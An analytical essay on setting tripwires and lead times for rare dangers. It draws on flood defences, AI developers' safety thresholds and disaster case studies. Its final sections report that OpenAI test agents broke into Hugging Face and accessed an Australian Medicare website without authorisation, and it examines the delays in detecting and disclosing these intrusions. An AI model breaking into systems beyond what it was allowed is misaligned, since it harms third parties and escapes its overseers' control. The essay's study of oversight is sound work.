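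### Working back from the danger

The size of the buffer depends on how fast the indicator moves and how long the response takes. In an invented example, a company decides that it needs much stronger security before its AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The security takes five months to install, and test results are a month old when they reach the board. So the company must set its threshold at the level the AI will reach six months before it gets to 160 hours.

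Call the danger level *D*, the response time *R*, the measurement delay *M* and the indicator's doubling time *T*. During the response and the delay, the indicator doubles (*R* + *M*)/*T* times, so it is multiplied by 2 to that power. The threshold is the danger level divided by that amount:

threshold = *D* × 2^(−(*R* + *M*)/*T*)

If the task length doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times in six months, and the threshold is about 57 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold is about 88 hours.

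Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it. If the company assumes seven months and the true figure is four, it will have less than three and a half months between crossing 88 hours and reaching 160, and its security won't be ready. If it assumes four and the true figure is seven, it will have ten and a half months and will only have paid for its security early.

Infrequent testing also lowers the threshold. A company that tests only once a quarter could cross the line the day after a test, so it should add three months to the delay. Its thresholds then fall to about 34 hours and 66 hours. AI companies also release models in steps, so one model might reach 50 hours and the next 100, with none near 57.

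The company would then need a way to measure AI performance on tasks of these lengths. METR's time horizons are the obvious choice, but in May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The tasks behind METR's original figures had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do most of it. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would take more than seven months to rise from 16 hours to 57, and the company couldn't rely on METR's measurements throughout that period.

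METR has since tried to extend the range with a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the lengths of these tasks are estimates, so the company would have to allow for errors in them as well as in the model's measured result. If it trusts only the old limit, it can put its tripwire at 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that would give it about 13 months' warning, more than twice what it needs.

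The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 131 days for the period since 2023, compared with 165 days on the earlier set of tasks. Much of the difference came from the older models, whose estimated horizons fell when METR changed the tasks. In the invented example, that revision alone would move the threshold from about 74 hours to 61.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may overestimate the speed of later doublings.

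Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the length of the tasks it could complete in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If he is right, a company relying on benchmarks to warn it of automated research would react too early. But benchmarks may be a better guide to some other dangers. Breaking into a computer is more like a benchmark task than choosing a research direction is, because the attacker can easily check whether it has worked.

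### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Lowering a threshold buys time at the price of more false alarms. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of arising in any year. A tripwire detects 90% of real cases, and goes off by mistake in 10% of the years when there is no danger. In 1,000 such years:

- the danger arises in 50, and the alarm goes off in 45 of them
- it doesn't arise in 950, and the alarm goes off in 95 of them

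Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about one in three, are real. Managers who have promised a drastic response to every alarm will usually regret responding, and after two or three false alarms they may stop. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert at considerable expense for an attack that didn't come. Historians often count this among the reasons its leaders hesitated in October.

The remedy is to make the first action cheap. If a full response costs £40 million and prevents a loss of £100 million when the danger is real, responding fully to all 140 alarms over the thousand years would cost £5.6 billion and prevent losses of £4.5 billion. The first action could instead be a second test that costs £1 million and is as accurate as the first. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the second would confirm about 40 of the 45 real alarms and only about 10 of the 95 false ones.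 Testing every alarm and responding fully only to the confirmed ones would cost about £2.1 billion and prevent losses of about £4 billion.

The company has to include the time the second test takes in its response time, though. If the test takes two months, the 57-hour threshold falls to 40 hours. A second test is also less useful if it shares a flaw with the first. For example, if both were biology quizzes, a model that had memorised the textbook would score misleadingly high on both.

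Other first actions can be a better use of the time than a test. The benefits department could pause its staff cuts for a month while it investigates, which would cost little and keep the caseworkers it might need.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences show how a public body can set tripwires decades ahead. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes against the high tides that storms push up from the North Sea. Walls and embankments also hold back the water. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has had a plan since 2012 for raising these defences as the sea rises. A fact sheet, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), gives the plan's thresholds. Water levels are heights above the standard reference level for British maps, and the "extreme level" is the height the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any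 year.

| Indicator | Threshold | Work to finish before then |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier closures per year, on average | 50 | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 m |
| Extreme level at Southend, near the river's mouth | 5.24 m | Raise the walls downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Extreme level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m |

The limit on closures protects the barrier itself, because closing it more often leaves engineers less time to maintain it and makes it more likely to fail. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave it open on more tides. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, records 50 closures between mid-2013 and mid-2014. Only two other years since 1982 had more than ten. A single-year threshold would have triggered action because of one stormy winter,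 even though the average number of closures per year was far below 50.

When forecasters aren't sure whether a tide will be high enough to require closing the barrier, the Agency closes it as a precaution. Each of these closures counts towards the 50, even if it turns out to be a false alarm. The plan assumes that by 2040 forecasters will predict every high tide to within 0.2 metres. If they can't, the Agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

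The Agency fixed the heights of the walls but can change when it builds them. It originally expected the sea to rise 90 cm by 2100, but its plan could be adapted to a rise of as much as 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). If the sea rises faster, the Agency builds the same walls earlier. It therefore doesn't have to choose the right climate projection now, as long as it notices in time which one is coming true.

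To do that, it checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the walls, and revises the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision. The Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040, though the new defences must still be working by 2070. It had concluded that it needed more time for planning and approval before construction, which in the formula's terms means the planners had underestimated the response time. It also raised its allowance for planning the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

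The Agency also has to keep its options open until 2040. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including new barriers at two sites downstream and marshes that could store flood water. Until it chooses, the Agency will need rights to the land for all seven, in an area where many other people want to build.

The plan is probably weakest on who must act. The Agency looks after only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% of their length, and other bodies and landowners are responsible for the rest. In most of London, an Act of 1879 lets the Agency do the work and bill the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to make an owner maintain a wall.

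The plan's hardest test is still to come, because it has not yet reached its thresholds or its most expensive decisions. It also benefits from an indicator that changes slowly. At Southend the sea rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, so thirty years at that rate would add only 11 cm. An AI indicator that doubles every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between five-year reviews.

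### What AI developers promised and what they did

In 2024, when Karnofsky described them, the leading developers' policies contained something close to a promise to stop developing or releasing models under certain conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded dangerous capabilities from "low" to "critical". The company could release a model only if its grade was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the grade was "high" or lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or release if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

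The companies first used these thresholds as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the tighter security and weapons filters of its third safety level, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology on similar grounds. Its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported the same precaution for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched both products with extra safeguards.

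The "Critical" designation followed within seven months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, around the time it published *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. It kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

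The thresholds led to safeguards and a partial pause, but none of these designations kept a model off the market. That isn't necessarily a failure, because an if-then commitment requires a delay only when the safeguards aren't ready, and OpenAI says they were. By then OpenAI had also changed the rule. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a "High" model and during development for a "Critical" one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Astra would have passed the 2024 rule, because that depended on the model's grade after safeguards. Under both versions, OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

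Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause. The company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while others carry on. Karnofsky had anticipated this in 2024, suggesting that early commitments could include an "escape clause" for when a developer outside the agreement was close to building something more capable. He also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing for large profits in the long run, and said governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

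In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a list of dated goals. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this in October, almost three months early. A goal like this has a measure and a deadline, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models become in the meantime.

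The new policy was harder to apply in November 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so the measurement can't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

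When a tripwire goes off also depends on how it is defined. METR attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI. If its share was 60%, AI alone would have raised the pace only about 1.5 times. But employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A threshold of doubled productivity, by such estimates, would have been crossed long before.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document from the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and under the lead-time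 formula, acting on an expected crossing is the right course.

The warning may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before outsiders learned of it. If an indicator doubles every four months, a delay that long means the threshold has to be set at half the level that would otherwise be safe. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had admitted to being slow to recognise some past accelerations.

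Anthropic was also considering further policy changes to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. These changes may be good, but a company that works out its response only as it reaches the threshold loses much of the lead time that a tripwire is supposed to provide.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's findings and used that right heavily. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

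Critics draw a harsher conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the findings should have surprised nobody and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, days before it said so. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists tripwires a cautious person would have written in 2020, including AI that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI has now done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so companies should pause until they know which safeguards they need.

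This list is weak evidence because it was written in hindsight. Someone writing one in 2020 might have chosen signs that still haven't appeared. The post is more convincing about how people get used to new capabilities. Each one looks a little less alarming when it arrives than it did beforehand, so developers who set their thresholds as they go are likely to set them too high. A dated promise guards against both problems, as long as the developer can't rewrite it alone.

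### Counting missed ranges

All these tripwires depend on somebody having named the thing to watch. Without a list of dangers, a forecaster can still set a tripwire on how often outcomes fall outside her 90% ranges. If far more than one in ten do, something is wrong with her model, even if she has no idea what.

Suppose she gives twenty ranges. If they are sound and independent, she should expect two misses, and will have six or more only about 1% of the time. She could therefore decide in advance to treat six misses as an alarm. The table compares that rule with a stricter one.

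| True share of outcomes outside her ranges | Chance of six or more misses | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ranges are sound) | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 58% | 76% |
| 40% | 87% | 95% |

With the six-miss rule, she would almost never raise a false alarm, but if her true miss rate were three times what it should be, she would fail to notice about two times in five. Five misses may be the better threshold, since the first action can be a small one.

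The 1% figure depends heavily on the forecasts being independent. If all twenty rested on the same assumption, they might succeed or fail together, and she could miss all twenty 10% of the time even with sound ranges. She should also choose the questions before she knows which are hard, and include some that will resolve within weeks, since a warning that takes five years to arrive is useless for most purposes.

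The direction of a forecaster's misses can help her find the cause. If her errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, six misses would all be too high or all too low only about 3% of the time. When that happens, she should look for something the questions have in common.

She also needs to promise an action. She might agree with her managers that after five misses, someone outside her team will examine the model's assumptions, and that until this is done, the company won't rely on the model for any decision it can't reverse within a year. This restriction protects the company while she looks for the fault.

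This alarm won't catch an event that arrives without smaller signs, but the battery surge probably had some. A range for each winter's peak would have given the grid forecaster only one result a year to check, nearly always from a cold evening. If she had also given weekly ranges for demand at different hours of the night, demand would have started to exceed them as more households bought batteries, well before the update made all the batteries charge at once. She would not have known about the update, but she would have had a reason to investigate what was using the extra electricity overnight.

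## Responding to an event that no one had listed

Weekly ranges might have shown the grid forecaster that something was using more electricity at night, but the update could still have arrived before she found out what. The control-room engineers would then face a record peak at three in the morning, with no scenario resembling it and no tripwire to trigger a planned response. Even without knowing about the batteries, they could cut off some customers to protect the rest, wake the people who know the network best, and start the reserve stations in case the peak lasts more than six hours.

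### Detailed plans and general routines

For *Surprise!* (2013), Baiocchi and Fox interviewed 15 people in 13 occupations about how they handle surprises at work. The interviewees included a heart surgeon, a test pilot, an ambassador, a police SWAT commander, two chief executives and an improv actor. Baiocchi and Fox were working at RAND for the US agency that runs the country's spy satellites.

All 15 interviewees were successful people with at least ten years' experience, because Baiocchi and Fox wanted to learn good practice. But they interviewed nobody known for handling surprises badly. If failed executives also stay calm and consult trusted colleagues, those habits can't explain why the interviewees succeeded. The interviewees were also describing their own behaviour from memory. Baiocchi and Fox acknowledge that so few interviews could lead to false conclusions, and their study is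 more useful as a source of ideas than as proof.

The main finding is that detailed plans suit controlled settings, while general routines suit chaotic ones. One American football coach, who worked on a marked field under fixed rules, had a playbook with a response for every combination of the opponents' formation, the position on the field and the stage of play. He could recall only one event truly outside it, a kick in a blizzard that landed behind the kicker. A former commander of Navy SEALs, the US Navy's special forces, planned only for the goal, the route and the main threats. Geese and passing civilians surprised his team more often than the enemy did, and he couldn't have written a plan for each surprise.

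Test pilots carry written instructions for engine failure and other common faults. For anything else, they follow a routine, "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means keeping the plane flying, then steering away from danger, then telling the team.

The ambassador explained that each emergency at an embassy was unlikely, but a few were bound to happen during a career. Suppose there are 100 possible emergencies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance in a given year. Over thirty years, any particular one has only about a 3% chance of happening, but there is a 95% chance of at least one. If the embassy wrote a plan for each, it would probably never use about 97 of them. Instead, the staff practised setting up a "task force" of key people, with office space and telephone lines, which they could use in any emergency.

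Baiocchi and Fox still recommend detailed plans for events that are likely or could be fatal. The engineers who run the Mars rovers have such a plan for losing contact with a rover. A radio signal can take 20 minutes to reach Mars, and a rover whose antenna pointed the wrong way would never receive instructions. The engineers therefore programmed the rovers to try to restore contact by themselves. The plan responds to the loss of contact, whatever caused it, so it may work even if nobody thought of the cause.

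The executives, diplomats and others who usually have hours or days to respond described much the same four steps:

1. They control their emotions, especially anger and overconfidence.
2. They take initial steps that will make a fuller response easier.
3. They gather trusted advisers and work out a plan.
4. They carry it out, making sure that everyone knows their role and tells outsiders the same thing.

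The second step lets people act while withholding judgement about the cause. On 11 September 2001, an Air Force general was in charge of much of the military's transport and supplies. After the first attack, he sent out only the units that almost any national emergency would require, which he had identified long before, and held the rest back until he knew where they were needed.

Almost none of the interviewees saw any use in waiting for the situation to become clearer before acting. Baiocchi and Fox suggest that this may partly reflect a common bias towards action. A person who can't yet explain an event should at least prefer first steps she can reverse.

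### Recognising what is happening

The researchers had expected people to respond differently to "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", but the interviewees found it more useful to ask whether they recognised what was happening. The SWAT commander described surrounding a house where armed men were holding hostages. Several people in dresses came out, more than he expected, and he couldn't tell whether they were escaping hostages, the suspects in disguise, or both. He had to keep everyone under control while he found out.

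A person can be at a loss even when she could have listed the event. The reverse also happens. When a hospital's computers failed for 67 hours, staff recognised the consequences without knowing the cause.

Someone who mistakes the event for a familiar one is in more danger than someone who knows he doesn't recognise it, because he will confidently choose a response that suits the familiar event.

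### How a fire crew lost both explanation and response

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed at Mann Gulch in Montana and joined a forest ranger already fighting a fire there. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Weick (1993) argues in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that they held on to this belief too long because they had a reason to ignore each sign of danger. For example, the flames looked intense, but the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat, and one of the men was taking photographs.

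Dodge was leading them towards the safety of the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned them round and led them up a steep slope. The flames were soon 30 feet high and advancing at about seven miles an hour. He shouted at the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass ahead. He told the men to lie down with him in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn, but none of them did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crack in the ridge, and the other 13 died.

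Weick argues that the men lost their understanding of the fire at the same time as they lost the organisation that might have helped them rebuild it. The second-in-command normally walked at the back and repeated orders, but Dodge had told him to lead the crew across the gulch while Dodge stayed behind for a quick meal. The line stretched out, and another man tried to take charge. When Dodge told the men to drop their tools, he was in effect telling them to stop being firefighters. By the time he gave the order that could have saved them, it sounded mad to them, and they were fully dumbfounded although a response was available.

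Dodge improvised a response. People had used escape fires on the prairies for more than a century, but nothing suggests that he knew this, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method doesn't work. He did know that a fire needs fuel and that, under the Forest Service's emergency rules, he should choose where the fire hit him.

Improvisation is one of four sources of resilience in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*. Another is knowing the other members' roles well enough to carry on if the group breaks up. A man who had imagined himself as foreman might have understood the second fire. The other two are doubt about whether one's knowledge is complete, and relationships in which people trust one another's reports and report honestly themselves. Weick thinks Sallee and Rumsey kept their fear under control partly because they stayed together.

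This last point is hard to test. Weick relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, and most of the men whose thoughts he infers had died in it. Sallee and Rumsey may simply have been faster, or closer to the crack.

The case for preparing people to understand an improvised response is stronger, because Dodge's idea worked but saved only him. Firefighters later learned to light escape fires, so crews could recognise what he had invented in a few seconds. Crews can still be caught, though. In 2013 a wildfire in Arizona killed 19 firefighters. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) uses Weick's ideas to examine the disaster.

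### What the hospital repaired and what it learned

The hospital stayed organised and so kept treating patients. A central team made the large decisions, such as cancelling operations, while each department worked out its own way of coping. The hospital had more trouble learning from what had happened.

According to *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, staff took about 36 hours to understand the failure fully. By then everyone had heard that a part had broken. Afterwards each department reviewed its own performance, and together they listed 104 lessons, most of them local and technical. The IT department also learned that contractors had left things in the system that it didn't know about, but this deeper lesson hardly spread beyond the department.

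Wears and Webb found no sign of a cover-up. The IT managers explained openly what they had found, but a broken part is easier to understand than a change to file permissions. Patients also needed care at all hours, which left little time for reflection. And parts of a new computer system were due to start running nine months later, so few people saw much point in studying the old one. But the new system would also come from an outside company and could accumulate undocumented changes in the same way.

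The University of Michigan's *Leading with Resilience in the Face of the Unexpected* advises leaders not to obsess over what they missed and to concentrate on recovery, workarounds and improvisation. That is good advice during an outage, but if nobody investigates the cause afterwards, the hidden faults will remain even though the hospital has replaced the part. The hospital could avoid this by deciding in advance that someone outside the emergency team will investigate once services are running and report by a fixed date.

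The managers who hire the contractors need the deeper lesson, but Wears and Webb allow that doctors may not, because doctors have to cope with a computer failure whatever causes it.

### What can be ready beforehand

An organisation can keep spare money, staff and equipment without knowing what they will be for, and this costs less if many kinds of emergency can draw on the same reserve. Suppose the grid company faces 20 unrelated threats, each with a 2% chance of happening in a given year. There is a 33% chance that at least one will happen but only a 6% chance of two or more, so a shared reserve large enough for one emergency would be enough in about 94% of years. If the company kept a separate reserve for each threat, most of them would sit idle.

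The calculation fails if the threats aren't separate. A storm might bring down power lines, flood a substation and keep engineers from getting to work on the same night. The reserve must also respond quickly enough, and the company's power stations did not on the night of the surge.

Staff also need the authority to stop work before they can explain what is wrong. Suppose a grid engineer is installing new software late at night and sees readings that make no sense. Stopping when nothing is wrong would cost £200,000. If something is wrong, each hour of delay will cost £5 million, and she needs two hours to reach a director. Call the chance that something is wrong *p*. On average, waiting costs £10 million × *p* and stopping costs £200,000 × (1 − *p*). She should stop if *p* is above about 2%.

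At that threshold she would be wrong 49 times out of 50, so formal permission is not enough. She won't use it if her managers punish false alarms.

People may also fail to speak up, or speak too gently. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife. According to Weick, the co-pilot of one had a strong hunch that the other was on the runway ahead, but said nothing when his captain began to take off without clearance. Linguists who studied cockpit conversations from Tenerife and another crash found that junior crew tended to soften their warnings into questions and hints, and that others were less likely to follow up on softened warnings. A company can agree on a plain phrase that means "stop" and have junior staff practise saying it to their managers.

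Some work can't stop. A surgeon can't leave halfway through an operation, and a power grid has to keep supplying hospitals. For such work, managers should decide in advance what the safest reduced service would be and who may order it.

A contact list is the easiest thing to prepare. The grid company needs the names and numbers of people it can reach at night at the battery makers, the telephone companies and the ministry, with a deputy for each. It can make the list without knowing what it will be calling about. People change jobs, so someone has to ring the numbers a few times a year to check them.

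### What exercises can show

The hospital had practised its emergency command system for hurricanes, then used it for a computer failure. It is encouraging that the practice helped in a different kind of emergency, but this is one case, with no similar hospital that hadn't practised to compare it with. The staff also had spare armbands, idle clerks and fewer patients than usual that week, so nobody can say how much of their success came from the exercises. The evidence from the ambassador's practised task force has the same weakness.

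Exercises can also reveal faults in a plan, and this benefit is easier to see. If the hospital's staff had tried the new registration method across departments on an ordinary day, they might have found the mix-up over a data field before it caused them to lose track of several patients.

Practising too narrow a range of events can make people worse at handling unfamiliar ones. The smokejumpers were experienced at putting out fires while they were small, which taught them little about large ones. Weick cites evidence that people under pressure fall back on their most ingrained habits, and at Mann Gulch that meant running. The SEAL commander and one of the chief executives told Baiocchi and Fox that very detailed plans made it harder to think creatively when something unplanned happened.

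An exercise for unlisted events should therefore include a period when nobody knows what is wrong. The test pilot, who also trained others, did this by letting a problem develop within safe limits while the trainee worked it out. The grid company could show its engineers only the readings from a strange night, without saying whether the cause was a fault, an attack or a new kind of customer. If it changed the cause each time, the engineers would get used to taking the steps that help in all three cases.

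### Whether the warnings were there

After most surprises, someone finds a warning that nobody acted on. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, that scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies. They think governments are often caught unprepared because decision-makers don't absorb the warnings. Decision-makers may hear a warning too early, be busy with current problems, or find it inconvenient.

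The paper's main example is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale. According to the paper, it didn't shock most AI researchers, who had been following China's published work. The policymakers were surprised because they didn't talk to those researchers often enough.

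Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Suppose 200 technologies a year leave a trail of promising papers and patents, and four of them go on to shock governments. Someone looking back will find that all four shocks came with warnings. But an official who had prepared for a shock from all 200 would have been wrong 196 times. Langan Riekhof and Lin recognise part of this problem when they say that the hard task is to pick out the developments that matter and that many announced breakthroughs turn out to be hype.

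A fair test would look for predictions written before January 2025 that a Chinese company would soon release such a model, and count how many similar predictions by the same people failed. The paper doesn't do this. It also describes how observers failed to imagine that engineers might tailor their software to the chips they had. American export controls had limited China's access to the best chips, and observers assumed that better models always required better chips. If this account is right, the officials had missed this possibility, and more meetings would have helped only if the researchers they met had thought of it.

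Institutions can also go wrong by accepting a warning that turns out to be false. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion US forces found no such programme. Langan Riekhof and Lin include this case in their list of surprises.

So the existence of a warning proves little by itself. The claim that officials rarely spoke to researchers is more useful, because a government can check whether it is true and, if so, cheaply arrange more contact. Several of the paper's other proposals don't depend on spotting the right warning, such as appointing someone to argue for preparing for events that seem unlikely, and rehearsing responses now. For example, quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects old secrets, and an agency can practise responding to their exposure without knowing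 when it will happen.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its later *Path to Astra*, and coverage by Fortune and Axios.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The breach took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it |
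| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own systems were probably responsible, and moved to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |

OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. Since February it had treated some of its models as having high hacking capability by its own thresholds. It may not have expected its own tests to harm another company, but a breach is a familiar kind of emergency, whoever causes it.

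The weakest part of the response was noticing and tracing the breach. OpenAI connected the breach with its own work nine days after it began and four days after the victim disclosed it. OpenAI began to contain the systems the same day. It was also able to stop valuable work for weeks, so someone there evidently had the authority to do so. Tracing an attack can be slow even for a well-prepared company, but a company has an advantage when the source is its own test, because it can keep complete records of the test and have someone watch them.

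### The Medicare portal

The July breach of Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its systems' past activity. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the review found one of these systems had earlier gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, 23 days before the Hugging Face breach began. If OpenAI had noticed it at once, it would have had about three weeks to act on the warning, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the breach.

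KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but the Australian government released documents in November that confirm it was June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these documents to reconstruct what happened next.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 55 days |
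| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time an official dealt with it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |
| From the email to a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September | 12 days |

For about the first 55 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government was prepared to detect the access. OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of runs, and Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it was the first time an AI agent was known to have entered the government's systems without permission. The government was therefore dealing with a familiar problem, unauthorised access to a public website, that had a new cause.

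Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had a mailbox for such reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. With a contact agreed in advance, OpenAI could have reached the right official within minutes, and the prime minister's office might have known that day. This would have saved most of the nine days, but none of the 84 that had already passed. Until the briefing, ministers weren't confident they knew what the system had done.

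The 29 days are the hardest to attribute to surprise, because OpenAI had a record of the event and knew whose website it was. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's procedures were not good enough. On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents. When an incident affects someone outside the company, OpenAI now intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible and the details later.

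The delay seems to have done little harm, because the site held statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that its system had reached patients' records. Marles called the impact relatively minor. But the system had also found a weakness in the website, and the government couldn't fix it until someone reported it. OpenAI had good reason to check its findings before blaming its own system, but it could still have sent a two-line message on 13 August that named the website and asked whom to call.
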